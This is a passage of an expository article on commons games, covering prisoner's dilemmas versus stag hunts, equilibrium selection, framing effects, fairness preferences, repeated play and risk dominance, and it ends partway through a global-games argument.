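# Cooperation or collapse: how players of commons games settle on an equilibrium, and how framing changes it

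## What does it mean for a shared resource to have two equilibria?

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, pasture, forest or aquifer, is one that many people can draw on and in which each unit one person takes leaves less for the others. Each user gains by taking more, but if they all do, the resource may collapse. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to work out whether it will. Some shared resources have a single stable outcome, overuse. Others have two, one in which everybody holds back and the resource lasts, and one in which everybody takes freely and it is lost. The payoffs alone then don't determine which outcome will occur, and details that look irrelevant, such as the name people give to the situation, may affect which one does.

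### Two crews and one lagoon

Suppose two fishing crews, A and B, share a lagoon. Each must decide whether to send out one boat or two without knowing the other's choice. One boat from each crew would leave enough fish to breed, but two from each would strip the lagoon. The table below shows the value of each crew's catch after costs, with crew A's payoff first in each cell.

**A prisoner's dilemma**

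| | B sends one boat | B sends two boats |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends one boat** | 8, 8 | 1, 10 |
| **A sends two boats** | 10, 1 | 2, 2 |

Crew A's best reply is the choice that earns A the most given what B does. If B sends one boat, A earns 8 with one boat and 10 with two. If B sends two, A earns 1 with one boat and 2 with two. A's best reply is therefore to send two boats in either case, and the same is true for B. Neither crew needs to guess the other's plans. Both send two boats and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 8 if both had sent one.

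A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Nash (1950) introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* and proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. We can find the equilibria in the table by checking whether either crew in each cell could earn more by changing only its own choice. At 8, 8, either crew can raise its payoff to 10 by adding a boat. In the two unequal cells, the crew earning 1 can earn 2 by adding a boat. At 2, 2, a crew that changes its choice drops to 1, so this is the game's only equilibrium, even though both crews would earn more at 8, 8.

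Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two accomplices in police custody who each get a lighter sentence by informing on the other. Defecting (here, sending two boats) earns a player more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium if the players meet just once. A book on village resources, hosted online by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an example of a prisoner's dilemma with less damage than in the lagoon. Two herdsmen earn 5 each if both graze one animal and 4 each if both graze two. If only one of them grazes two, he earns 6 and the other earns 3.

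Now suppose a crew that sends two boats when the other sends one earns 6 instead of 10, with all other payoffs unchanged, perhaps because even a third boat disturbs the breeding grounds enough to spoil its own catch.

**A stag hunt**

| | B sends one boat | B sends two boats |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends one boat** | 8, 8 | 1, 6 |
| **A sends two boats** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

These are the payoffs of a fishing example in the FAO's *Co-ordinated contributions*, a later chapter of the same book. If B sends one boat, A now earns 8 by sending one and 6 by sending two, so A should hold back. If B sends two boats, nothing has changed: A earns 1 with one boat and 2 with two, and should send two. A's best reply is to copy B, and B's is to copy A. Going through the cells again, a crew that leaves 8, 8 loses 2 and a crew that leaves 2, 2 loses 1. In the lopsided cells both crews would like to move. So the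 game has two equilibria in which the crews make definite choices. (In a third, each crew randomises and sends a single boat one time in three.)

In the cooperative equilibrium (8, 8), players hold back or contribute, and the resource is secure. In the failure equilibrium (2, 2), they take freely or give nothing, and lose the resource.

The name "stag hunt" comes from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, and each is tempted by a passing hare that he could catch alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. If both row, they get where they want to go, and the worst position is to row while the other man sits idle. Some economists call the stag hunt an assurance game, because each player lacks assurance about the other. In a later lecture, Skyrms (2007) moves between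 the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt by changing a single payoff, the reward for defecting on a cooperator, which is 4 in his prisoner's dilemma and 2 in his stag hunt.

Let *R* be each player's payoff when both cooperate, *P* each player's payoff when both defect, *T* the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, and *S* the payoff from cooperating with a defector. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, *R* exceeds *P*, so everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and *P* exceeds *S*, so nobody wants to be the only cooperator. In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* is greater than *R*, so a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, whereas in a stag hunt *T* is less than *R*, so a player loses by doing so. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) defines the stag hunt by the same three inequalities, *R* > *P*, *P*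 > *S* and *R* > *T*. Which real fisheries and pastures satisfy *R* > *T* is an empirical question.

### Hardin's tragedy

Most discussion of shared resources has started from the pessimistic case. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) argued that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." His example was a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it but bears only a fraction of the cost of the extra grazing, because that cost is shared among all the herdsmen. He therefore keeps adding animals, and the others reason the same way until the pasture fails.

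*The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) traces the idea to Aristotle, who remarked that people take least care of what they hold in common, and to William Forster Lloyd, whose 1833 work strongly influenced Hardin. It also notes that the argument assumes that anyone may use the resource, and that users care only about themselves, lack trust, and cannot communicate effectively or make binding agreements. Many real commons do not fit this description. A village pasture, for example, often belongs to a definite group with rules about who may graze what.

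Hardin's story of the pasture does not quite produce a prisoner's dilemma, though textbooks commonly present it as one. Diekert (2012) wrote the story out as a table in *The Tragedy of the Commons from a Game-Theoretic Perspective*. If every herdsman keeps one cow, each gets 1. A herdsman who alone adds a second cow gets almost 2, and if all of them add one, each gets 0. But a herdsman who refrains while the others add cows still gets nearly 1, which beats 0, so universal overgrazing is not an equilibrium. Diekert does not suppose that Hardin meant this, and he shows that models that track the resource stock over time can reproduce the loss of all profit that Hardin feared. Still, his table shows that the phrase "tragedy of the commons" specifies little about the payoffs, which determine whether restraint can sustain itself.

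A public good is like a common-pool resource in that everyone has access to it, but one person's use does not necessarily leave less for others. Dietz and colleagues give public radio and scientific knowledge as examples. The danger is that too few people contribute, since listeners can enjoy public radio without paying for it. People who limit their fishing and people who contribute to a radio station both give up something of their own for a benefit that others share. Experimenters study cooperation with games based on both kinds of resource, and either kind of game can have one equilibrium or two.

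### Why "they will play an equilibrium" is not a prediction

Someone who knows the payoffs and expects the crews to reach an equilibrium can predict what they will do in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the stag hunt, where both the preserved lagoon and the stripped one are equilibria. Equilibrium selection is the problem of saying which equilibrium players will reach when a game has more than one. Nash observed at the end of his 1950 paper that all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs in two-player games of pure conflict, but that this need not hold in general. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) wrote in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* that deductive analysis often fails to single out one equilibrium and needs a theory of equilibrium selection as well.

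A crew's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so even sensible crews may not reach the equilibrium that pays 8. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B sending one boat. Sending one boat then earns A an average of 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and sending two earns 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 1/3. If A thinks *p* is 1/2, it expects 4.5 from one boat and 4 from two, so it sends one. If A thinks *p* is 1/5, it expects 2.4 from one boat and 2.8 from two, so it sends two. Two crews with the same payoffs can therefore reason equally well and still make opposite choices. This could not happen in the prisoner's dilemma, where two boats earn more than one at every value of *p*.

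Strategic uncertainty is doubt about what the other players will do, even when everyone knows the payoffs. More information about the lagoon does not remove it. Knowing that the other crew would also prefer 8 to 2 does not remove it either, as the FAO chapter explains. A may be certain that B would like both to hold back and still fear that B, unsure of A, will play safe by sending two boats. B can have the same fear about A, and nothing in the table rules out either fear.

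Which equilibrium players reach may depend on their history, whether or not it is the better one. The FAO book describes two users of a shared resource who have long worked with an old technique that pays them 2 each. A new one would pay 3 each, but only if both adopt it. Both users keeping the old technique is an equilibrium, and so is both adopting the new one. According to the book, they will probably stay with the old one, whereas a single owner would switch at once. Theorists have also proposed ways to rank equilibria using the payoffs alone, for instance by how much doubt about the other player each equilibrium can withstand. But any such ranking is an addition to the idea of equilibrium and has to be tested against evidence.

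### What a frame is

If the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium players choose, something else may, such as the game's frame. The frame is the wording or presentation of the game, which an experimenter can vary while keeping the actions, the payoffs and the players' information the same. Three kinds of frame recur in research on cooperation.

The simplest way to change a game's framing is to change its name. In a well-known pair of experiments, researchers gave people a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Community Game" or the "Wall Street Game", with the same rules and payoffs under both names.

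Another kind of framing describes the same act as giving or as taking. *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play* (Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt, 2010) uses a public-good game in which each of three players divides 20 units between a private and a public account. The experimenter multiplies the public total by 1.5 and splits it equally among the players. If all three contribute 8, each keeps 12 and finishes with 24. The experimenter could instead place all 60 units in the public account at the start and let each player withdraw up to 20. Withdrawing 12 would then have the same consequences as contributing 8 in the original game. The frames differ in where the money starts, and so in whether a cooperative person feels she is giving something up or leaving something alone.

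The last kind is the pre-filled default, which Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) define in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* as an option that stays selected unless the player overrides it. In their experiments with AI language models as players, the text under the instructions might include a preset extraction of 18 for this round and a note that the player can change it. Fosgaard and Piovesan (2015) used a similar device with people in *Nudge for (the Public) Good*. They pre-filled the decision screen of a public-good game with numbers matching the strategy of either a free rider or someone who gives as much as others do.

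Defaults don't perfectly fit the definition of a frame. One of the wordings that Montero-Porras and colleagues tried begins "The system suggests", and a player could reasonably take that as advice from somebody who understands the game. If so, the two versions no longer contain the same information. Names can raise the same doubt, though less strongly, since an experimenter presumably had a reason for choosing them.

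### When a frame can matter

If a crew cares only about its catch and has already settled on how likely the other crew is to hold back, its decision depends on four payoffs and that probability. Renaming the lagoon changes none of these, so it should not change the decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, a new name should not change the decision even if it changes the crew's expectations, because the crew's best choice is the same whatever the other crew does.

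In a stag hunt, a frame can change what players do when they are unsure what the others will do. Suppose that under a dull name crew A gives B a one-in-four chance of sending a single boat. A then expects 2.75 from sending one boat and 3 from sending two, so it sends two. Suppose that a warmer name raises A's estimate to 40 per cent. A now expects 3.8 from one boat and 3.6 from two, so it sends one. A need not feel any warmth itself. It only has to expect B to respond to the name, or expect B to expect that of A. If B reasons the same way, both crews send one boat and each is right about the other. A rise from 50 to 90 per cent would change nothing, because A would already send one boat at 50 per cent. The same frame can therefore have a large effect on one group and none on another, depending on how close its members' expectations are to the break-even point.

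Dufwenberg and colleagues illustrate the idea with one stag hunt under two titles. Both players get 9 if both choose *a* and 7 if both choose *b*. If they choose differently, the one who chose *a* gets nothing and the other gets 8. With these payoffs, a player should choose *a* only if at least seven-eighths sure that the other will. If the game is called "the let's-get-9 game", players may well expect each other to choose *a*, whereas they may expect *b* if it is called "the let's-get-7 game". The example is a thought experiment, and its titles strongly suggest which choice to make. Most real frames are vaguer, and the three economists acknowledged that nobody had a comprehensive theory of how frames change beliefs.

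They also describe how a name can affect behaviour without changing expectations about what others will do. Suppose someone divides $1,000 with a stranger who can only accept. The stranger's behaviour is certain, but if the exercise is called "let's split a grand", the divider may believe that the stranger expects half and may feel guilty about giving less. Such a player cares about more than money. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about money has no reason to cooperate, whatever they expect the other player to do. So if a new name changes how people act in that game, it must have affected something besides their forecasts of each other's moves, or some of them have misunderstood the game.

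## When is a tragedy of the commons a coordination problem?

Lowering one payoff in the lagoon example from 10 to 6 gave the two crews a second equilibrium, in which both hold back. Real commons can have a cooperative equilibrium for at least four reasons. What a user loses by taking more may depend on how much the others take. The group may have to reach some threshold of cooperation to keep the resource. Users may dislike earning more than their neighbours, or they may expect to meet again. In all four cases, the equilibrium in which cooperation fails remains, so users still have to coordinate on the cooperative one.

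### Costs that depend on what others do

The economist Amartya Sen separated the two kinds of problem in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), while writing about how much a society should save for the future. He used two games with many players, which Hammond (2008) restates in modern terms in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. In both games, everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. The "isolation paradox" is a many-player prisoner's dilemma. In the "assurance problem", a player does better by defecting unless all the others cooperate, in which case the player does better by cooperating. The assurance problem therefore has two equilibria, but the cooperative one is fragile because a player who expects even one defector should defect too.

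Runge (1981), in *Common Property Externalities*, applied Sen's distinction to grazing land and argued that the tragedy of the commons is an assurance problem, not a prisoner's dilemma. His doctoral thesis of the same year, *Institutions and Common Property Externalities*, gave the argument at length. The argument starts from the herders' costs.

Suppose two herders earn 12 for each animal they raise. The first keeps *a* animals and the second keeps *b*. If the first herder's costs are *a*² + *b*, each of his neighbour's animals costs him 1, however many he keeps himself. His profit, 12*a* − *a*² − *b*, is highest at 6 animals whatever *b* is. Economists call such costs separable. When costs are separable, each herder has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the first herder's costs are instead *a*² + *ab*, each of the neighbour's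 animals makes each of his own more expensive to feed. He then does best with (12 − *b*)/2 animals, which is 4 if the neighbour keeps 4 and 2 if the neighbour keeps 8. Runge thought that costs on a shared range were almost bound to be nonseparable in this way, and concluded that herders overgraze mainly because they are uncertain about one another.

That conclusion does not follow from nonseparable costs alone. The example above is a simple case of Runge's own cost function. If both herders have such costs, the only equilibrium is for each to keep 4 animals and earn 16, although each would earn 18 if both kept 3. If they can choose only 3 or 4, a herder who keeps 4 while the other keeps 3 earns 20 and the other earns 15, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. For selfish herders who meet once, nonseparable costs are necessary for a second equilibrium but not sufficient.

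For a commons to be an assurance problem, an extra animal must cost its owner more when the neighbour grazes lightly than when the neighbour grazes heavily. Costs of *a*² + *ab* have the opposite effect. The extra animal costs more when the neighbour grazes heavily, so the best reply to heavy grazing is light grazing. The same is true in Diekert's version of Hardin's pasture. The condition could be met if grass regrows only while total grazing stays below some limit. The animal that takes the herd over the limit would then ruin the grazing for everyone, including its owner, while adding an animal to an already bare range would do no further damage. Social rules could work the same way. Runge stressed that people who break a rule that others observe become conspicuous and lose their reputation, and they presumably lose less of it where everybody breaks the rule.

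Runge adapted his assurance payoffs from a game about a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart, replacing the two outings with light and heavy grazing, and did not derive them from the cost function. In the resulting payoffs, a herder who grazes heavily alone does worse than one who grazes heavily alongside his neighbour, which is implausible for a pasture. The game would still have two equilibria without that detail, but they depend on light grazing being the best reply to light grazing, which Runge assumed.

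Three years later, Runge was more cautious. *The Innovation of Rules and the Structure of Incentives* (Runge 1984) offered the two-equilibrium commons as a conjecture to be tested empirically. In its example, somebody proposes to limit entry to a fishery. While few people respect the limit, ignoring it pays more than respecting it. Once a critical mass respects it, the catch improves enough that respecting it pays more. When nearly everyone respects it, ignoring it pays more again, because one more person's restraint no longer seems necessary to protect the stock. The cooperative equilibrium therefore includes some free riders, and a fishery that starts below the critical mass slides back to open access.

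### A target the group has to reach

A threshold can make one person's contribution decisive, which gives a selfish player a reason to contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* illustrates this with 25 supporters of a proposal that needs 13 votes. Voting is a nuisance, but each supporter would put up with it to win. If exactly 12 others vote, one more vote decides the result and is worth casting. Otherwise, an extra vote changes nothing. So in equilibrium, either nobody votes or exactly 13 people do. The 13-vote equilibrium depends on supporters having a good idea of how many others will vote. If they know very little, each has such a small chance of casting the decisive vote that staying home is always better, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

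In the collective-risk game, the group has to reach a target to be sure of avoiding a disaster. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on a six-player version in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Each player starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, or 20 per player if split equally. If the pool reaches it, the players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability *p*.

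Let *x* be the total that one player gives. She keeps 40 − *x* if the group reaches the target. If it doesn't, she keeps that amount with probability 1 − *p*, so her expected payoff is (1 − *p*)(40 − *x*). Assume that players care only about their own expected payoff and that each simply chooses a total.

Giving nothing is an equilibrium whenever *p* is below 1. Suppose the other five players give nothing. The sixth has only 40 units, so the group will miss the target whatever she does. Every unit she gives lowers her expected payoff by 1 − *p*, which is positive, so she should give nothing. The same reasoning applies to all six. (If the loss is certain, she ends up with nothing in any case. Giving nothing is then still an equilibrium, but so are some other ways of missing the target.)

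An equilibrium that reaches the target exists only if *p* is at least one half:

1. The pool must hold exactly 120 units. Totals are even, so if it held 122 or more, some contributor could give 2 units less and the group would still be safe.
2. With exactly 120 in the pool, any player who gives less causes the group to miss the target. Having done that, she does best to give nothing at all, which leaves her with an expected 40(1 − *p*).
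3. A player who gives *x* therefore has no reason to change only if 40 − *x* is at least 40(1 − *p*), which means that *x* is at most 40*p*.
4. Six players who each give at most 40*p* raise at most 240*p*. This reaches 120 only if *p* is at least 1/2.

If *p* is at least 1/2, a contribution of 20 from everyone is an equilibrium, because each player keeps 20 and could expect no more than that by giving nothing. At a risk of 90 per cent, for example, a player who gave nothing would expect only 4, but at 30 per cent she would expect 28 and should give nothing. Huynh and colleagues prove that letting players react to one another over the ten rounds does not change the totals in any equilibrium in which players do not randomise.

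When the risk is below one half, a group keeps more on average by giving nothing, so giving nothing is not a coordination failure. At a risk of 30 per cent, the group can expect to keep 168 of its 240 units, compared with 120 if it pays for safety. Players who strongly dislike risk might still want to pay, because their critical risk would be lower. Above one half, giving nothing is the worse of the two kinds of equilibrium. In experiments, human groups have reached the target mostly when the risk was high.

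Players can also cooperate without contributing equally. When the risk is 90 per cent, a player will contribute as much as 36 units if the group would otherwise miss the target. Four players could therefore give 30 each while the other two give nothing. Each of the four keeps 10 units, more than the 4 she could expect to keep if she gave nothing and the group missed the target. All six may agree that the group should reach the target but disagree about who should contribute.

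### Players who care about fairness

People who care about how their earnings compare with other people's may have two equilibria even if the money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002), in *Appropriating the Commons*, analysed this possibility with a model of "inequity aversion" that Ernst Fehr had developed with Klaus Schmidt. In a group of *n* players, the utility of player *i* is

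*U*ᵢ = πᵢ − [αᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σⱼ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σⱼ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0)

where πᵢ is the player's own money payoff and the sums run over all the other players. The first sum adds up how far the player is behind each person who earns more, and αᵢ measures how much she minds. The second adds up how far she is ahead of each person who earns less, and βᵢ measures how much she minds that. The model assumes that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that βᵢ lies between 0 and 1. A selfish player has αᵢ = βᵢ = 0. In a two-player game, someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to the other player.

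In the lagoon's prisoner's dilemma, a crew that sends two boats while the other sends one earns 10, and the other earns 1. Being 9 ahead reduces the first crew's utility to 10 − 9β, compared with the 8 it would get by holding back. So if both crews have a β above 2/9, it is an equilibrium for both to hold back. It is still an equilibrium for both to send two boats, because a crew that held back alone would earn less and also fall behind. With these two equilibria, the game is a stag hunt in utility, although it is still a prisoner's dilemma in money.

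Falk and colleagues studied a larger commons, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues had used in laboratory experiments. Eight players each decide how many units to take. A player who takes *x* units when the group takes *X* in total earns

π = 10 + 18*x* − 0.25*xX*

Each unit is worth less the more the group takes. A selfish player keeps taking more until another unit adds nothing to her earnings, which happens when 18 − 0.25*X* − 0.25*x* = 0, where *x* is the amount she takes and *X* is the group's total. If all eight players take the same amount, *X* is 8*x*, so each takes 8 units and the group takes 64. The group would earn the most by taking 36 units, or 4.5 each, which would raise each player's earnings from 26 to 50.50. The costs here are nonseparable, as Runge required, yet selfish players have only one equilibrium, at 64 units.

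Now suppose that all eight players dislike being ahead, and that each currently takes the same amount *x*, somewhere below 8. If one of them takes slightly more, her earnings rise at a rate of 18 − 2.25*x* per unit. Everyone else's fall at a rate of 0.25*x*, so her lead over each of them grows at a rate of 18 − 2*x*. She will leave things as they are if β(18 − 2*x*) is at least as large as 18 − 2.25*x*. Rearranging gives

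*x* ≥ 72(1 − β)/(9 − 8β)

She will not take less than the others either, since that would cost her money and put her behind them. Any common level between this bound and 8 is therefore an equilibrium if the condition holds for every player. The player with the smallest β sets the bound for the whole group. If the smallest β is 0.6, the players can sustain about 6.9 units each, or 55 in total, which is better than 64 but still well above the ideal of 36. To sustain 36, every player would need a β of at least 0.875.

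Concern for fairness can also make overuse worse. If all the players dislike being behind, there are equilibria in which each takes somewhat more than 8. Anyone who cut back would earn more money, but the others would gain even more, leaving her behind.

One selfish player is enough to remove all these additional symmetric equilibria. Suppose everyone takes 7 units and so earns 28 from the resource, on top of the fixed 10. A player who takes 8 instead earns 30 from it, and the others drop to 26.25. If her β is 0.6, her lead of 3.75 lowers her utility by 2.25, to 27.75, so she is better off staying at 7. If she is selfish, she gains 2 by taking 8. A selfish player likewise gains by taking more at any other common level below 8, and by taking less at any level above it. So however much the other seven care about fairness, all eight can take equal amounts in equilibrium only if they take 8 each.

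Even if just a quarter of people are selfish, which Falk and colleagues considered optimistic, only about one in ten randomly drawn groups of eight would have no selfish member. Some frugal equilibria in which players take different amounts can survive selfish members, but only if at least five of the eight players are unselfish and those five dislike being ahead strongly relative to how much they dislike being behind. Falk and colleagues doubted that many people are like that. Four of the six last-round totals they cite from the experiments lay between 60 and 64. This only weakly supports their model, because a group of entirely selfish players should also take 64.

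The two accounts make different predictions when players can pay to fine one another after seeing what each has taken. If all players are selfish, none will pay for a fine in the last round, so the threat of fines should change nothing. In the fairness model, people who have fallen behind a heavy taker may pay to reduce her earnings, and others may join in because they don't want to be better off than those who paid. If there are enough such people and fining is cheap enough, a selfish player does better to take the same modest amount as everyone else. The group can then sustain a frugal equilibrium even with selfish members. Participants in the experiments did pay to fine the heaviest takers.

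### Players who will meet again

Selfish players can also sustain cooperation if they play the same game repeatedly. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one, which may reflect impatience or the probability that there will be a next round.

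Skyrms simplifies the repeated game by allowing only two strategies. A player who follows Always Defect never cooperates. A player who follows Trigger cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Two Trigger players get 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who uses Always Defect against Trigger gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Trigger is the better reply to Trigger, or at least as good, if

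3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't help, because the player would face the same comparison then. In the notation used for the lagoon, the minimum δ is (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). For the crews in the lagoon's prisoner's dilemma, it is (10 − 8)/(10 − 2), or only 0.25, because defecting gains them little compared with what they lose when cooperation ends.

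Always Defect remains an equilibrium however much the players care about the future. Against someone who always defects, Trigger gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, so it always earns one unit less than Always Defect would. The table shows the row player's expected payoff when δ is 0.6.

**The repeated prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.6**

| | Other plays Trigger | Other plays Always Defect |
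|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| **Always Defect** | 6.5 | 2.5 |

These payoffs form a stag hunt. Skyrms gets the same result from a slightly different prisoner's dilemma, also with a probability of 0.6 that play continues. He notes that his game remains a prisoner's dilemma if the probability is below 0.5. He says the prospect of future rounds replaces the problem of cooperation with a different problem rather than solving it, because each player now has to trust that the other is playing Trigger.

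The argument requires that players never know which round is the last. If they do know, selfish players will defect in that round because they have no future cooperation to lose. Since cooperating in the round before can't change that, they will defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Runge saw this as a weakness of attempts to explain cooperation by repetition, and preferred to treat the commons as an assurance problem from the start.

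Restricting the players to two strategies also hides some of the difficulty. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* points out that a repeated prisoner's dilemma has many efficient equilibria, some better for one player and some for the other. For example, sufficiently patient players could sustain an arrangement where the second always cooperates and the first defects only in every third round. The first would average about 3.7 a round and the second 2, which is still twice what the second would get from permanent defection. If each player insists on the arrangement she prefers and punishes the other for departing from it, both may end up defecting permanently. Players in the collective-risk game at high risk face a similar problem, since they also have to settle who bears the cost.

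### When there is nothing to select

Without any of these features, a prisoner's dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium for players to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics therefore consider the game a poor model of cooperation, because it makes getting rational players to cooperate a problem with no solution. So in such a game, a frame can make a selfish player cooperate only by changing what she values or how she understands the game.

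A small change in values could be enough to create a cooperative equilibrium. In the lagoon, a name that raised both crews' β from 0.1 to 0.3 would do this by taking them past the 2/9 threshold. The crews would then have to trust each other to choose that equilibrium, so the name might also have to influence their expectations.

A frame could change a player's understanding by making a single encounter feel like part of a longer relationship, in which betrayal has consequences. It could also encourage quasi-magical thinking, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky's term for acting as if your own choice influenced the outcome when you don't really believe it does. Hammond shows that this can sustain universal cooperation in Sen's isolation paradox. For that to happen, each player has to act as if nearly everyone will cooperate if she does and hardly anyone will if she doesn't.

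Experimenters control the money payoffs but not how much participants care about fairness. If two people with a β above 2/9 play the lagoon game, they are already in a stag hunt, even though the money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Renaming the game could change what they do just by changing what each expects the other to do. So a frame that changes behaviour in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma need not have changed anyone's values, because some of the players may not have been selfish to begin with.

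## Which equilibrium does theory say will be chosen?

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten ranked equilibria by payoff and by how unsure players can be of each other's choices before they would do better to switch strategies. The two rankings differ in many stag hunts, and Harsanyi later changed his mind about which should take priority.

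### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibria do. In a stag hunt, the cooperative equilibrium is always payoff dominant.

Risk dominance takes more work to define. Suppose two crews fish another lagoon, where each earns 90 if both hold back and 60 if both take freely. If only one takes freely, it earns 45, perhaps because the village fines a crew that breaks ranks alone, and the other earns 30. Let *q* be the probability that crew A assigns to B taking freely. A then expects

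- 90(1 − *q*) + 30*q* = 90 − 60*q* from holding back
- 45(1 − *q*) + 60*q* = 45 + 15*q* from taking freely

The two are equal when 75*q* = 45, so *q* is 0.6. A should hold back even if it thinks B slightly more likely than not to take freely. This break-even probability is the basin of attraction of holding back. For any cooperative action, the basin is the highest probability of the other player defecting at which cooperating is still the better reply. In the notation used earlier,

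basin = (*R* − *T*) / [(*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)]

Here *R* − *T* is what a player loses by defecting on a cooperator, and *P* − *S* is what she loses by cooperating with a defector.

In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. Cooperating is therefore risk dominant when its basin is larger than one half, that is, when *R* − *T* is larger than *P* − *S*. In the new lagoon these differences are 45 and 30, so holding back is both payoff dominant and risk dominant. The same is true of the stag hunt in the original lagoon, where the basin is 2/3.

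If the payoff of a crew that takes freely alone rises from 45 to 75, the loss from breaking a cooperative arrangement falls to 15, and the basin falls to 15/45, or 1/3. Two crews that hold back still earn 90 each, compared with 60 each if both take freely, but a crew should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will too. Payoff dominance now favours holding back, and risk dominance favours taking freely. *Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) uses the same game, with smaller numbers, as its main example of this conflict.

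Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) illustrate the conflict with a bet in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*. If you accept the bet, you win $10,000 if a second person, whom you cannot contact, accepts a similar one, but you lose $90,000 if that person declines. The better equilibrium is for both of you to accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90 per cent sure the other person will too. Van Damme and Carlsson thought many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

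The size of the basin does not depend on how much better the cooperative equilibrium is. If each crew in the new lagoon got an extra 100 whenever the other held back, mutual cooperation would pay 190 and defecting alone 145, but the basin would still be 0.6. Harsanyi and Selten regarded this as a virtue. They showed that risk dominance is the only ranking for such games that meets four conditions, including that games with the same best replies must receive the same ranking. Payoff dominance violates that condition. If each crew instead got an extra 40 whenever the other took freely, both taking freely would pay 100, more than the 90 from both holding back. Taking freely would become the payoff-dominant equilibrium, even though each crew's best reply to any belief would be unchanged.

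For games where the rankings conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, arguing that rational players can rely on one another to see their common interest. Van Damme found their arguments unconvincing and reports that they had doubts themselves, prompted by an objection from the game theorist Robert Aumann. In the conflict game, a crew that plans to take freely earns 75 if the other crew holds back and 60 if it doesn't. It would therefore promise restraint whatever it planned to do, so the other crew learns nothing from the promise. Harsanyi and Selten conceded that players could not count on reaching the better equilibrium by talking unless rationality was already defined to include payoff dominance.

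Seven years later, Harsanyi (1995) proposed a different procedure in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*. It measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, estimates from those incentives how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selects the most likely one. It does not compare the equilibria's payoffs. By 1995, other theorists had found two separate reasons to expect the risk-dominant equilibrium.

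### Slight doubt about the payoffs

In a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error, so the players are slightly unsure which game they are playing. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), van Damme and Carlsson proved that, as these errors shrink towards zero, players in two-by-two games who reason carefully enough must choose the risk-dominant action.

Rousseau's hunters can illustrate the proof. Each of two hunters gets 1 if both stay at their posts and catch the stag, and nothing if he stays alone. A hunter who leaves to chase hares gets *x* whatever the other does. If both know that *x* is, say, 0.7, there are two equilibria. But suppose that *x* depends on how many hares are in the forest, and each hunter can only look around and estimate it. Beforehand, every value in a range stretching below 0 and above 1 is equally likely. The reasoning then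 goes as follows:

1. A hunter whose estimate is above 1 chases hares, because they are worth more to him than the stag could be.
2. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 1 knows that the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than his own. There is at least an even chance that the other will leave, so staying is worth at most 1/2. He leaves too, and so does a hunter whose estimate is just below 1.
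3. The cutoff above which everyone leaves is now slightly lower. At the new cutoff, the other hunter is again at least as likely as not to leave, so staying is still worth at most 1/2. The cutoff keeps falling as long as it is above 1/2.
4. The same reasoning works from the other end. Below 0, hares are not worth the trouble and both hunters stay. At 0, each has at least an even chance of company, so staying is worth at least 1/2 and beats leaving. This cutoff keeps rising until it too reaches 1/2.

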